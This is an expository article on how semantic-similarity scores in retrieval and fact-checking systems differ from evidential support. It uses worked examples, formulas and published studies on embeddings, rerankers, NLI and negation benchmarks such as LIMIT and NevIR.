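# Semantic similarity versus evidential support in AI-assisted fact verification

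## What similarity, relevance and evidential support each measure

Automated fact verification is the use of software to judge a written claim, such as one from a politician's speech, a social media post or an AI system's own answer, against other texts. The software looks for documents that bear on the claim and returns a verdict, sometimes with citations. Much of the search consists of comparing the claim with stored texts and keeping the closest ones. When a language model does the comparing, engineers call the result semantic similarity, a number that is high when two texts share a subject and much of their meaning. Evidential support is how far a text ought to move a reasonable person's confidence that the claim is true. Similar texts often support each other, which makes the search useful, but a flat denial of a claim can also score high on similarity because it covers the same subject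 in nearly the same words.

### From claim to verdict

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes the pipeline that had become standard by then. A program or an editor picks out a claim worth checking. The system looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, because people repeat false claims. If it finds none, it searches a collection such as Wikipedia for documents, takes the sentences in them that most resemble the claim, and passes the claim and sentences to a classifier. The classifier returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. The system selects both the documents and the sentences by their similarity to the claim, before any component tests whether the sentences support or refute it.

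Large language models have since replaced many of the components, but the order of the steps is the same. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tests them on splitting a claim into smaller claims, finding evidence, and writing a justification together with a verdict. The final step has also expanded. In 2026, the CheckThat! lab, a recurring competition in automated fact-checking, added a task in which systems write the full article that a fact-checking organisation would publish. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one entry.

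*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry in more detail. Each of the 1,158 test claims came with about eight source articles. The software cuts the articles into overlapping two-sentence chunks and ranks the chunks by their similarity to the claim. A slower model then rescores the candidates, and a rule keeps any one web address from dominating the selection. A language model plans and writes an article of 250 to 450 words, which should cite a source after every factual sentence. An auditor then checks the citations. When a factual sentence has none, the auditor uses similarity only to shortlist chunks, and a separate model checks whether any of them implies the sentence. The auditor adds a citation only if that model is confident enough that one does.

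The organisers gave competitors the verdict along with the claim, so the task measured how well a system could explain a verdict, not whether it could reach one. Nakov and colleagues cite interviews with staff at 24 fact-checking organisations, most of whom did not expect tools to automate verdicts in the foreseeable future. They did want help finding evidence. The interviews predate current language models, but the division of labour the fact-checkers had in mind, in which machines search and people judge, fits what similarity scores do well.

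### How a machine measures closeness

Take an invented claim: "The Ashmere reservoir was full at the end of March 2024." The older way to search for evidence, lexical retrieval, looks for shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets out beside the formula for vectors. For a query $Q$ and a document $D$,

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

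Here $f(t,D)$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is its length, avgdl is the average document length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the engineer sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words, so a match on "Ashmere" counts for far more than a match on "March". The fraction levels off as a word recurs and never exceeds $k_1+1$. A document about the same water that uses none of the claim's words scores zero.

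Embeddings are the way round that. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model assigns to a text, after training that places texts which people use or label as related close together. Breuer and Meyer (2024), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, give the usual length as between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and illustrate the idea with three words. "Cat" and "car" differ by one letter, yet the vector for "cat" lies nearer to the vector for "dog". The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $A$ and $B$:

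$$\cos(\theta)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

If two texts are represented by the vectors $A=(3,4)$ and $B=(4,3)$, the numerator of the cosine formula is $3\times4+4\times3=24$, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is $24/25=0.96$. Doubling $A$ to $(6,8)$ doesn't change the cosine, since only direction matters. Cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Breuer and Meyer note that scores for text run from about 0 to 1 in practice, so two contradictory sentences don't score −1, as someone new to the subject might expect. They also give the textbook explanation that sentences with different meanings should score low. This depends on what "different" means, because a sentence and its denial are about almost the same thing but would be made true by completely different facts.

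A dense retriever, or bi-encoder, applies this at scale. It computes a vector for every stored document in advance and a vector for the query when it arrives, then returns the nearest neighbours, the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Computing the document vectors in advance makes retrieval fast, but *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the model has to compress each whole document into one vector before any query arrives, so the vector may lose details that a later query depends on.

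Most serious systems therefore add a reranker, often a cross-encoder, which scores the query and one candidate document together as a single input. *CeQe* (2026) explains that engineers reserve it for a small candidate set because it improves quality but takes far more computation per document than the first search. In the biomedical comparison, the reranker rescored the top 30 candidates from dense retrieval and achieved the best precision, but it could not recover a decisive passage ranked below those 30.

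*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a retrieval system for British clinical guidelines, defines the reranker's score as the likelihood that a document accurately addresses the query. This score measures relevance better than a comparison of two separately computed vectors does. However, a guideline that recommends a drug and one that forbids it can both score highly, because both address the question of whether to prescribe it.

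### Evidence as a shift in probability

In American courts, evidence is relevant under Rule 401 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011) if it would make some fact even slightly more or less probable, provided the fact matters to the case. The committee that drafted the rule added that relevance is a relation between an item of evidence and what someone wants to prove, not a property of the item itself.

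Philosophers study the same relation under the name of confirmation, and they have put numbers on it. Write $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false, and Bayes's theorem turns that ratio into a change of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

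Suppose a checker has a 0.8 probability of finding a certain passage if the reservoir was full that March and a 0.2 probability if it was not. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so a checker who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.6, the ratio would be one sixth and the passage would be evidence against the claim, so the checker should drop from 50% to about 14%. A passage giving the year the reservoir opened is equally likely to be found whether or not the reservoir was full that March, so its ratio is 1 and the checker should stay at 50%, however close the passage's embedding is to the claim's.

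Support in this sense is a change in probability, which is easy to confuse with the final probability. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease, which raises the probability that the patient is ill but can still leave it low. Similarly, the passage with the ratio of 4 supports the claim, but for a checker who began at 1%, it raises the claim's probability only to about 4%.

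Other measures of support exist, and philosophers disagree about which is best. One subtracts the initial probability from the final one. By that measure, the same passage gives a support of 0.30 to the checker who began at 50% and about 0.03 to the checker who began at 1%, while the likelihood ratio is 4 for both. The ratio is therefore convenient for thinking about search, because it separates what the passage contributes from what the reader already believed. Glass and McCartney defend it on more formal grounds. The leading measures agree on whether a passage supports a claim, counts against it or leaves its probability unchanged. Nobody has true values of $P(E\mid H)$ for sentences from the web, so the ratio is used here to describe what a verdict should reflect.

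### Entailment, relevance and trust in the source

The usual tool for the verdict step is natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment (the premise guarantees the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example of contradiction in which one sentence describes a little girl in a lush green field and the other describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. Annotators evidently apply the labels more loosely than strict logic would allow, since the sentences could describe two different girls.

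Entailment and contradiction are the two ends of the likelihood scale. If the evidence guarantees the claim, then $P(E\mid\neg H)$ is zero and the ratio is infinite; if the evidence rules the claim out, the ratio is zero. Everything in between is labeled "neutral", whether the ratio is 4 or 1. Much real evidence falls in this range. The goal of defeasible NLI, a variant of the task, is only to determine whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, people sitting around a rectangular table may be having a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes this less likely without strictly excluding it. Entailment also has a direction, whereas the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. "The reservoir was full throughout March" entails the claim about the end of the month, but not the reverse.

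"Relevance" is a confusing term because search engineers apply it to documents that address a query, while courts apply it to evidence that changes the probability of something. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, had to separate the two meanings when they wrote instructions for annotating evidence on a scale from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). They told annotators that a sentence about a president eating at a restaurant on a Friday is no evidence either way on whether the president ate there on a Tuesday. The two statements share a topic and nearly all their words. Conversely, a statement that a person has reading glasses is evidence that the person has poor sight, although the two texts may share no wording about eyes.

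Even evidence that is relevant in the legal sense may not be enough to settle a question. As the committee's note on Rule 401 puts it, "A brick is not a wall." *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from tests of AI assistants that search records of past conversations. An assistant was asked how many days a camera's remote shutter release had taken to arrive. The search returned the record of the order, placed on February 5, along with several other memories about photography. The record of the arrival on February 10 was less similar to the question and fell below the cutoff. The assistant then gave an answer about selling an old tripod.

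The verdict "not enough information" applies when the available evidence does not settle a claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that such a claim can still be true or false in the world, so the verdict describes the evidence rather than the claim's truth. A similarity score does not naturally represent this verdict, because a search always has a nearest neighbour, and that neighbour can score high even when nothing in the collection would settle the claim.

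Many annotation schemes deliberately leave out the reliability of the source. Walden and colleagues define supporting evidence as sentences that, if true, would give a reader more reason to believe the claim. That is sensible for an annotator who can't check the source, but a fact-checker also has to consider whether the sentences are likely to be true. For example, the evidence might be that a website printed the sentence "Ashmere reservoir is full". If the site prints such a sentence 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9. A site that copies whatever is going round might print it 60% of the time in either case, for a ratio of 1. Because the sentence is identical on both sites, its cosine similarity to the claim and its NLI label are also the same.

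### One claim and four passages

Suppose a collection holds four passages that might bear on the reservoir claim, all from sources a checker has reason to trust. The middle column shows how similar to the claim we would expect an embedding model to rate each passage.

| Passage | Resemblance to the claim | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "At the end of March 2024, Ashmere reservoir stood at capacity." | Very high | Supports it |
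| "The Ashmere reservoir was not full at the end of March 2024." | Very high, perhaps the highest | Refutes it |
| "The Ashmere reservoir, which opened in 1931, supplies 40,000 homes." | Fairly high | None |
| "Over Easter, walkers picked their way among the ruins of the old village, which the water normally covers." (local paper, April 2024) | Low | All but rules it out |

The passage about the walkers is as strong evidence as the plain denial for anyone who knows that Easter Sunday fell on March 31 in 2024. But it names neither the reservoir nor the month, so a search that kept the three nearest passages would probably drop it and keep the one about the opening date. If the collection lacked the paraphrase and the denial, the nearest passage would have no bearing on the claim, and the passage that refutes it would still be further away. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and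 Fact Verification* (2026) proposes putting the smallest set of sentences sufficient to verify or refute the claim first, which would place the passage about the walkers near the top.

The resemblances in the table are informed guesses, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured case. It takes a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations, which says that additional funding may be available for a university grant programme, and compares it with two altered versions using cosine similarity, the usual measure. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not" gave 0.98, so the negated sentence scored as closer to the original than the emphatic one.

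This example is a single sentence, chosen to make a point and scored by one embedding model (SONAR). The sentence is also long, so changing one word has little effect on the vector. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other either, since funding that may be available may also not be. Still, the pair shows that two sentences can score 0.98 despite a reversal of emphasis that would matter to any grant applicant. The same paper also contains a reason not to dismiss cosine similarity. Kersting and colleagues tested how well a plain cosine baseline separated faithful rewrites of regulations from distorted ones. It did worse than their own method, but its area under the curve was still 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They had made many of the distortions blatant, which they say inflates the baselines' scores.

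Real evidence can also have low semantic similarity to the statement it supports. *ReGround* (2026) pairs reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the lines, figures and tables that the comments are based on. The mean cosine similarity across the pairs was 0.377. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.98 because it comes from a different embedding model, and for figures and tables the comparison used only the captions. The mean also doesn't show whether unrelated passages would have scored lower. But a system that required high similarity before accepting something as evidence would have rejected most of these pairs.

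Walden and colleagues tested how well several retrievers find the sentences in the body of a Wikipedia biography that bear on a claim in its opening section. Stella, a dense retriever with one vector per text, returned 38% of the annotated evidence sentences in its top five results. BM25, which only matches words, returned 56%, and reranking its top ten results with a reasoning model raised this to 63%. Retrieval was much harder when the evidence was spread over two or three sentences, each of which might look weak alone. A language model supplied the evidence labels, though in a pilot it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Stella's lower score is surprising if one expects embeddings to capture meaning, but the result does not generalise to every dense retriever.

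Some researchers have tried to measure evidential support directly. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) breaks arguments into clauses and counts two arguments as close only where their parts entail each other, which left just 7% of the possible pairs connected. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) treats evidential relevance as something a retriever should learn separately, using feedback from the verification step, and notes that suitable training labels are scarce. Most working systems use neither approach and have only a similarity score, which takes little compute and is good at narrowing millions of passages to a few dozen.

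## What a single similarity score can and cannot represent

A claim and its denial usually get similar embeddings, mainly because of how engineers train the models. Most of the measured failures come from what the models have learned, and vectors of the same size could in principle do better. Some researchers argue that no training could fix the problem, because the cosine of two vectors has mathematical properties that evidential support lacks. A few of their arguments do establish limits that training cannot remove.

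### How training decides which texts are close

Most embedding models are trained contrastively on pairs of a query and a matching document, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a headline and its article. The model embeds a batch of these pairs, and a program computes the similarity of every query to every document in the batch. Each query's own document is the positive, and the other queries' documents serve as negatives, so nobody has to label texts as unrelated.

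A formula called InfoNCE then turns the similarities into one number, the loss, which training drives down. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, write it out for queries with several matches. With one match per query and $M$ queries in the batch, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,d_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,d_k)/\tau)}$$

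Here $q_i$ is a query, $d_i$ is its match, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small constant that magnifies differences. The fraction is the match's share of the total over all documents in the batch. Each training step changes the model's weights to raise the similarity of the match and lower that of the negatives, giving the most weight to the negatives with the largest shares.

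Suppose the query is the claim that the Ashmere reservoir was full, the temperature is 0.1, the match is a paraphrase that scores 0.80, and the only negative is a recipe that scores 0.30. The recipe's term is $e^{-5}$ times the paraphrase's, or about 0.7% of it, so the loss is only 0.007 and the model has almost nothing left to learn. If the batch also contains the claim's denial, with a score of 0.78, the denial's term is 82% as large as the paraphrase's, the paraphrase's share falls to 55%, and the loss rises to 0.60. Training would then push the denial's score down strongly. But a random batch from millions of pairs will almost never contain the denial of one of its own texts. The negatives are texts such as recipes and football reports, which a model can distinguish from the match by topic alone.

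Engineers usually build a similarity model from a language model that learned from the contexts in which words occur. A claim and its denial occur in much the same contexts, so the model starts out representing them as similar, and ordinary training does little to separate them.

When Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) built training data for *Is CLIP ideal?*, they ran into a further problem with models that match captions to images. The caption "An image without a turtle" is true of nearly every other image in the batch, but the loss counts all of those images as wrong answers. The training signal would be correct only if every other image contained a turtle.

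### Contradictions as negative examples

Engineers can also put the denial in the batch deliberately. NLI collections are suitable for this because many of their premises come with one sentence that follows from the premise and another that contradicts it. The supervised version of SimCSE, a widely used training method from 2021, treats the entailed sentence as the match and adds the contradicting one to the bottom of the fraction. In the reservoir example, adding the denial raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.60.

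How much a model learns from contradictory sentences depends on how the sentences differ. If one describes a girl in a green field and the other a girl in a desert, a model can tell them apart by the scenery without learning anything about the word "not".

InfoNCE also depends only on the gaps between scores. At a temperature of 0.05, a contradiction that scores 0.2 below the paraphrase adds only 2% as much to the sum in the loss's denominator, so training does little to separate them further. The contradiction may end up at 0.6, below the paraphrase at 0.8 but far above an unrelated recipe at 0.1. A search that keeps the nearest few texts would still retrieve it, and the score would not show that it is a contradiction.

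The training loss has only two categories, match and non-match, so a text that contradicts a claim falls into the same category as an unrelated text, such as a recipe. If training succeeded completely, contradictions would score as low as recipes, and the nearest neighbours of any claim would be texts that agree with it. This would be worse for a fact-checker than partial success, because the system would find support for any claim as long as someone had written some.

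### Symmetry

According to *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026), one reason ordinary vectors cannot express entailment is that cosine similarity is symmetric. A high similarity between "dog" and "animal" does not show which includes the other.

The argument is sound for entailment, and it also applies to the strength of support. Suppose the reservoir has a 0.4 probability of being full at the end of March and a 0.2 probability of being full throughout the month. "Full throughout" has an infinite likelihood ratio as evidence for "full at the end", but the ratio is only 4 in the other direction, so no symmetric score can equal both.

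A symmetric score could still, in principle, distinguish support from refutation, because both relations are symmetric. If one statement makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable, and contradiction holds in both directions. The score could therefore be positive for every supporting pair and negative for every refuting pair.

Symmetry is also easy to avoid. It holds only if the same encoder processes both texts in the same way. Many retrievers use separate encoders for queries and documents, or a single encoder with a different label in front of each. Swapping which text is the query and which is the document can then change the score.

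### The triangle inequality

Angles between vectors obey a triangle inequality: the angle from A to C is at most the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°. If A–B and B–C both have that cosine, then A and C are at most about 36° apart, and

$$\cos(A,C)\ge 2(0.95)^2-1=0.805$$

Contradiction is not transitive. "Ashmere was full" and "Ashmere was at capacity" both contradict "Ashmere was half empty", but they agree with each other. So no embedding space can make a very high cosine mean contradiction and a lower one mean agreement. If "Ashmere was half empty" had a cosine of 0.95 with each paraphrase, the paraphrases would need a cosine of at least 0.805 with each other. For this reason, SparseCL, a method for finding contradictions that a later section describes, adds a second measure to the cosine.

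Support is not transitive either, since one claim can support a second, and the second a third, even when the first rules out the third. For example, if a playing card is the two of hearts, it is red. Learning that a card is red doubles the probability that it is the king of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. But the two of hearts cannot be the king of hearts. If both supporting pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in an embedding space, the contradictory pair would have a similarity of at least 0.805.

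This constraint is strict only when the cosines are close to 1. If the two supporting pairs each have a cosine of 0.7, the lower limit for the remaining pair is −0.02, which rules out very little. A designer could avoid the constraint by accepting moderate scores for texts that support each other, but those texts would then no longer be very close together in the space.

### Where contradictions can go on the scale

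Many systems compare a similarity score with a cutoff and keep whatever scores above it. If paraphrases score highest and off-topic text scores lowest, a system will mistake contradictions for support when they score near the paraphrases, and discard them as evidence when they score near the off-topic text. If contradictions score in the middle, they get similar scores to neutral sentences, like the one about the year the reservoir opened, and a second cutoff can't separate the two.

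This argument describes current systems well, but it leaves out the possibility of a score that ranks contradictions below off-topic text. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is such a score. It is 1.4 for a passage with a ratio of 4, −1.8 for a passage with a ratio of one sixth, and 0 for both the opening date and the recipe. So one number is enough to represent support. A system that had this number would keep passages from both ends of the scale, whereas a nearest-neighbour search returns only those at the top.

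Cosine similarity can represent such a scale only in simple cases. Two statements can have opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1, but three statements cannot all have vectors opposite to one another. The squared length of the sum of $n$ unit vectors is $n+n(n-1)\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is their average cosine. Since a squared length is never negative, $\bar{c}$ is at least $-1/(n-1)$. For "full", "half full" and "empty", the average can be no lower than −0.5. For the 101 statements that put the reservoir at 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%, each of which contradicts all the others, it can be no lower than −0.01, which in practice is the score of unrelated text.

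Cosine similarity can separate supporting, refuting and other pairs of texts, but geometry limits the size of the gaps between them. For any $n$ texts, there are unit vectors whose pairwise cosines follow any pattern of positive, zero and negative values, as long as none exceeds $1/(n-1)$ in absolute value. (A symmetric table with ones on its diagonal and entries that small everywhere else is always the table of cosines of some set of unit vectors.) Supporting pairs could be slightly positive, refuting pairs slightly negative, and all other pairs exactly zero. For a thousand texts, though, this construction may need a thousand dimensions and gives gaps of only about 0.001, so a trivial rewording could flip the label.

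### How many sets of results a vector can return

Weller and colleagues ask how many dimensions a search needs in order to keep such gaps wide. Their search covers $n$ documents and returns $k$ of them. They require that for every possible set of $k$ documents, some query vector scores everything in the set above everything outside it by at least $2\gamma$. The number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

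$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, query vectors that return different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which in $d$ dimensions holds at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest that researchers use have about 4,096.

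To test working models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents that each list what one person likes. Each query is as simple as "who likes apples?" and has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. BM25 scored almost perfectly, but its score fell by more than 89% on a small version of the test in which the documents used synonyms.

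One version of LIMIT has only 46 documents, and 12-dimensional vectors can represent it if a program optimises them directly for the test. Embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions still failed to find all the right answers in their top 20. Their failure therefore lies in what they learned or in how they turn text into vectors, not in a shortage of dimensions. Training one model on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the 46 documents and 1,000 queries together instead of comparing vectors, made no mistakes.

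A reply from May 2026 makes the theory look less pessimistic. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that, for $n$ documents and sets of size $k$, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient to get close to the widest gaps that any number of dimensions would allow. Because the growth is logarithmic, going from a million documents to a billion with sets of 10 multiplies the required number of dimensions by only about 1.6.

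They also show that the widest possible gap $\gamma$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ however long the vectors are, and it narrows as the result set grows. For sets of 100 the limit is 0.05, so the value of 0.1 used to calculate the figure of 425 dimensions cannot be reached.

The choice of loss also affects how many dimensions are needed. Weller and colleagues optimised free vectors, with no text behind them, so that for every possible pair of documents, some query would return that pair. Using the InfoNCE loss, they extrapolated from small cases that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about 4 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the exercise with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each combination of query and document separately as a match or not. They needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolated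 ceiling therefore came largely from the training method. However, five dimensions guarantee only that matching documents score higher than the others, possibly by a tiny margin, and neither experiment tested a model that has to produce vectors from text.

Neither paper is about negation. The theorems count sets of documents regardless of what the documents assert, and Weller and colleagues say they cannot predict which types of combination a model will fail on. "All the passages that support this claim and none that deny it" describes one of a vast number of sets, and that set may be easy to return. The figures above also assume that every possible set is the right answer to some query, which is much more than fact-checking requires.

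### Negation in image-text models

Kang and colleagues do address negation, in the setting of CLIP, a model from OpenAI that embeds images and captions in a shared space. They argue that no space of this kind can represent both the basic content of images and negation. They set three conditions for negation:

- A caption is less similar to its own negation than other captions are.
- An image of a chair is less similar to "not a chair" than to other captions.
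- "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar than "chair" and "penguin", since many images fit both of the negated captions.

The proof starts with $M$ concepts whose vectors are spread out evenly, so that any two have a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$. The best vector for "not a chair" is as close as possible to the images of everything else and as far as possible from the image of a chair, which makes it the exact opposite of the chair vector. But if every negation is an exact opposite, "not a chair" and "not a penguin" have the same cosine as "chair" and "penguin", which breaks the last condition.

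The conditions only require some similarities to be lower than others, so they don't imply that a negation's vector must be the exact opposite of its concept's. For example, 11 concepts can have unit vectors arranged so that any two have a cosine of −0.1. The vector for each negation can then be the sum of 0.6 times the opposite of its concept's vector and 0.8 times a unit vector that is shared by all negations and at right angles to every concept. "Not a chair" then has a cosine of −0.6 with "chair", 0.06 with "penguin" and 0.60 with "not a penguin", which satisfies all three conditions. The proof rules out one natural way of representing negation, but not others.

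A stricter condition would be impossible to satisfy. Read literally, "not a chair" is true of every image without a chair. If a text needed a cosine of at least 0.95 with every image it is true of, the triangle inequality would force images of penguins and teapots to have a cosine of at least 0.805 with each other. Kang and colleagues deliberately require less.

Geometry thus allows a useful kind of negation, and in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether CLIP uses it. They ranked photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many types of object. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. For the query "no X", a photo without the object outranked a photo with it only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

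They then split each text embedding into the part that the plain object's embedding accounts for and the remainder. The remainder alone ranked photos without the object first 68% of the time. So the embeddings contain some information about negation, but the object's name outweighs it when the similarity score uses the whole vector. Giving the remainder more weight raised the overall figure from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the remainder favored the wrong photos, ranking the correct ones first only 17% of the time, and giving it more weight could not fix this.

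Retraining did not help much. Five versions of CLIP that other teams had fine-tuned on negated or deliberately confusing captions scored between 9% and 19% on the "no X" test, against 11% for the original. Scoring the photos for "X" and subtracting the result from 1 outside the model gave 88.7%. The subtraction reverses the ranking for "X", so the 88.7% reflects only how well CLIP detects objects, and a separate program has to detect the "no".

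Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in how a similarity score combines evidence, not in the encoders. For simple negation, I would put more emphasis on the encoder if it were free to change, because a text encoder that produced the opposite of the object's vector for "no X" would reverse the ranking under the same score.

 The encoders in these tests have not learned to do that.

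Text retrievers behave similarly. In *NSFL*, Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026) tested six encoder set-ups, some for images and some for text. Adding "not B" to a query moved the scores in the same direction as adding "B" for 69–78% of the candidates. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, give a reason to expect a plain cosine to miss some information. They summarised the same sentences by averaging the word vectors and by taking the vector of a special marker. In two language models, the two summaries were almost at right angles, yet they did about equally well on a large set of linguistic tasks. The information was in weighted combinations of dimensions, which the cosine doesn't pick out. These models weren't trained for similarity search, so the result applies only partly to retrievers.

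### Getting more out of the vectors

If embeddings contain information that cosine similarity does not capture, a system can change the query, the comparison or the embedding itself. The simplest change is to add an instruction to the query. A retriever that accepts instructions can embed "find passages that contradict this claim" together with the claim, which changes the query vector and its nearest neighbours. The same claim can then have one vector for support and another for refutation, although the model still has to learn where to put them. Promptriever, a retriever trained on varied instructions, did better than other single-vector models on LIMIT, but LIMIT contains no contradictions and so does not test whether the model can find them.

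Another option is to handle the logic outside the encoder, as the subtraction from 1 does. Vexler and colleagues score the parts of a query separately and together, and use the differences to correct the ranking. On NevIR, a negation test described in the next section, their method raised pairwise accuracy from 0.256 to 0.508. The method requires the query to be split into parts beforehand, which is easier to do for "running shoes but not Nike" than for a politician's sentence.

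A small classifier can also replace the cosine. Moreira and colleagues trained one, together with the encoder, on pairs of sentence embeddings from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. The classifier took the premise's vector, the hypothesis's vector and the difference between them, and correctly labelled 85.7% of pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two separately computed vectors can therefore hold most of the information required for this task. However, such a classifier, like a reranker, has to run on each pair, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour index cannot search with it. It also can't recover information the encoder never stored. When Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's existing embeddings to judge where objects were in an image, it scored close to chance.

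Moreira and colleagues propose a larger change, which is to represent each text as a subspace instead of a single direction. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. General statements get subspaces with more dimensions, and a specific statement should lie inside the more general ones that it entails. If $P_p$ and $P_h$ are the matrices that project onto the subspaces of the premise and the hypothesis, the score is

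$$\text{NIS}(P_h\mid P_p)=\frac{\text{Tr}(P_pP_h)}{\text{Tr}(P_p)}$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and for a projection it equals the number of dimensions of the subspace. If the premise is a line inside the hypothesis's plane, the score is 1. If the roles are reversed, the score is ½, so it depends on which statement is the premise. If a statement has projection matrix $P$, its negation is the subspace of all vectors at right angles to the statement's subspace, with projection matrix $I-P$.

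On ordinary SNLI, the subspaces barely beat the classifier, at 85.8% against 85.7%. The difference was much larger on 600 generated pairs that combined simple hypotheses with "and" or "and not". On the 300 pairs with a negation, subspace models reached an area under the curve of 90–96%, where guessing gives 50%, while classifiers on ordinary vectors got 49–69%. But none of the models had to process the word "not", because a program negated the hypothesis by computing $I-P$ for the subspaces and by subtracting one vector from another for the baselines. The baselines' classifiers had never trained on such inputs. The test shows that the subspace operation for negation works once something else has recognised the negation in the text.

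Moreira and colleagues' model also had the problem of the shared middle band. Its scores cluster near 1 for entailment, lean toward 0 for contradiction, and centre on about 0.5 for neutral pairs. They found the score unreliable for neutral pairs and added a separate classifier for them. SNLI has few pairs on unrelated subjects, so the results provide little evidence about whether off-topic text would score in the same range as contradictions.

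For search, the subspace score reduces to a dot product. Each projection matrix in the largest version can be flattened into a vector of 16,384 numbers, and the division by the trace applies only to the stored text, so a standard index can handle it. The model therefore still compares two separately computed vectors and returns one number. The score depends on direction because the model treats the two texts differently, and the model represents negation with an operation that ordinary embedding models have not had to learn.

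## Controlled tests with texts that differ only in what they assert

Researchers test how much of a claim's meaning an embedding captures by building minimal pairs, which are two texts that are almost identical but assert different things. Topic, style and most of the vocabulary stay fixed, so they can't help a model choose between the two. On the best-known test of this kind, embedding models still fail on most pairs. Rerankers and language models do much better, and some of their remaining errors may come from faults in the test.

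### One pair from NevIR

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages, each about 113 words long. Both passages in one pair describe how cheaper stainless steel replaced nickel in coins in the later 20th century. One adds "except in the United States and Canada", and the other adds "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas". A crowdworker wrote a query for each passage. "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" was written for the "except" passage, and the same question without the negation was written for the "throughout" passage.

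The crowdworkers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages. This ruled out "except" and "throughout", and it means that counting shared words gives a search almost no way to distinguish the passages. TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, got 2% of pairs right, and Weller and colleagues attribute those successes to partial matches such as "version" and "versions", which their rule allowed.

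A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right passage first for both queries. Flipping a coin for each query would give ½ × ½ = 25%. A model that ignores negation would score 0%, because it ranks the same passage first for both queries and so gets one right and one wrong in every pair. A score below 25% can therefore result from ignoring negation. A model that reversed the meaning of negation would get nearly every query wrong instead of half of them.

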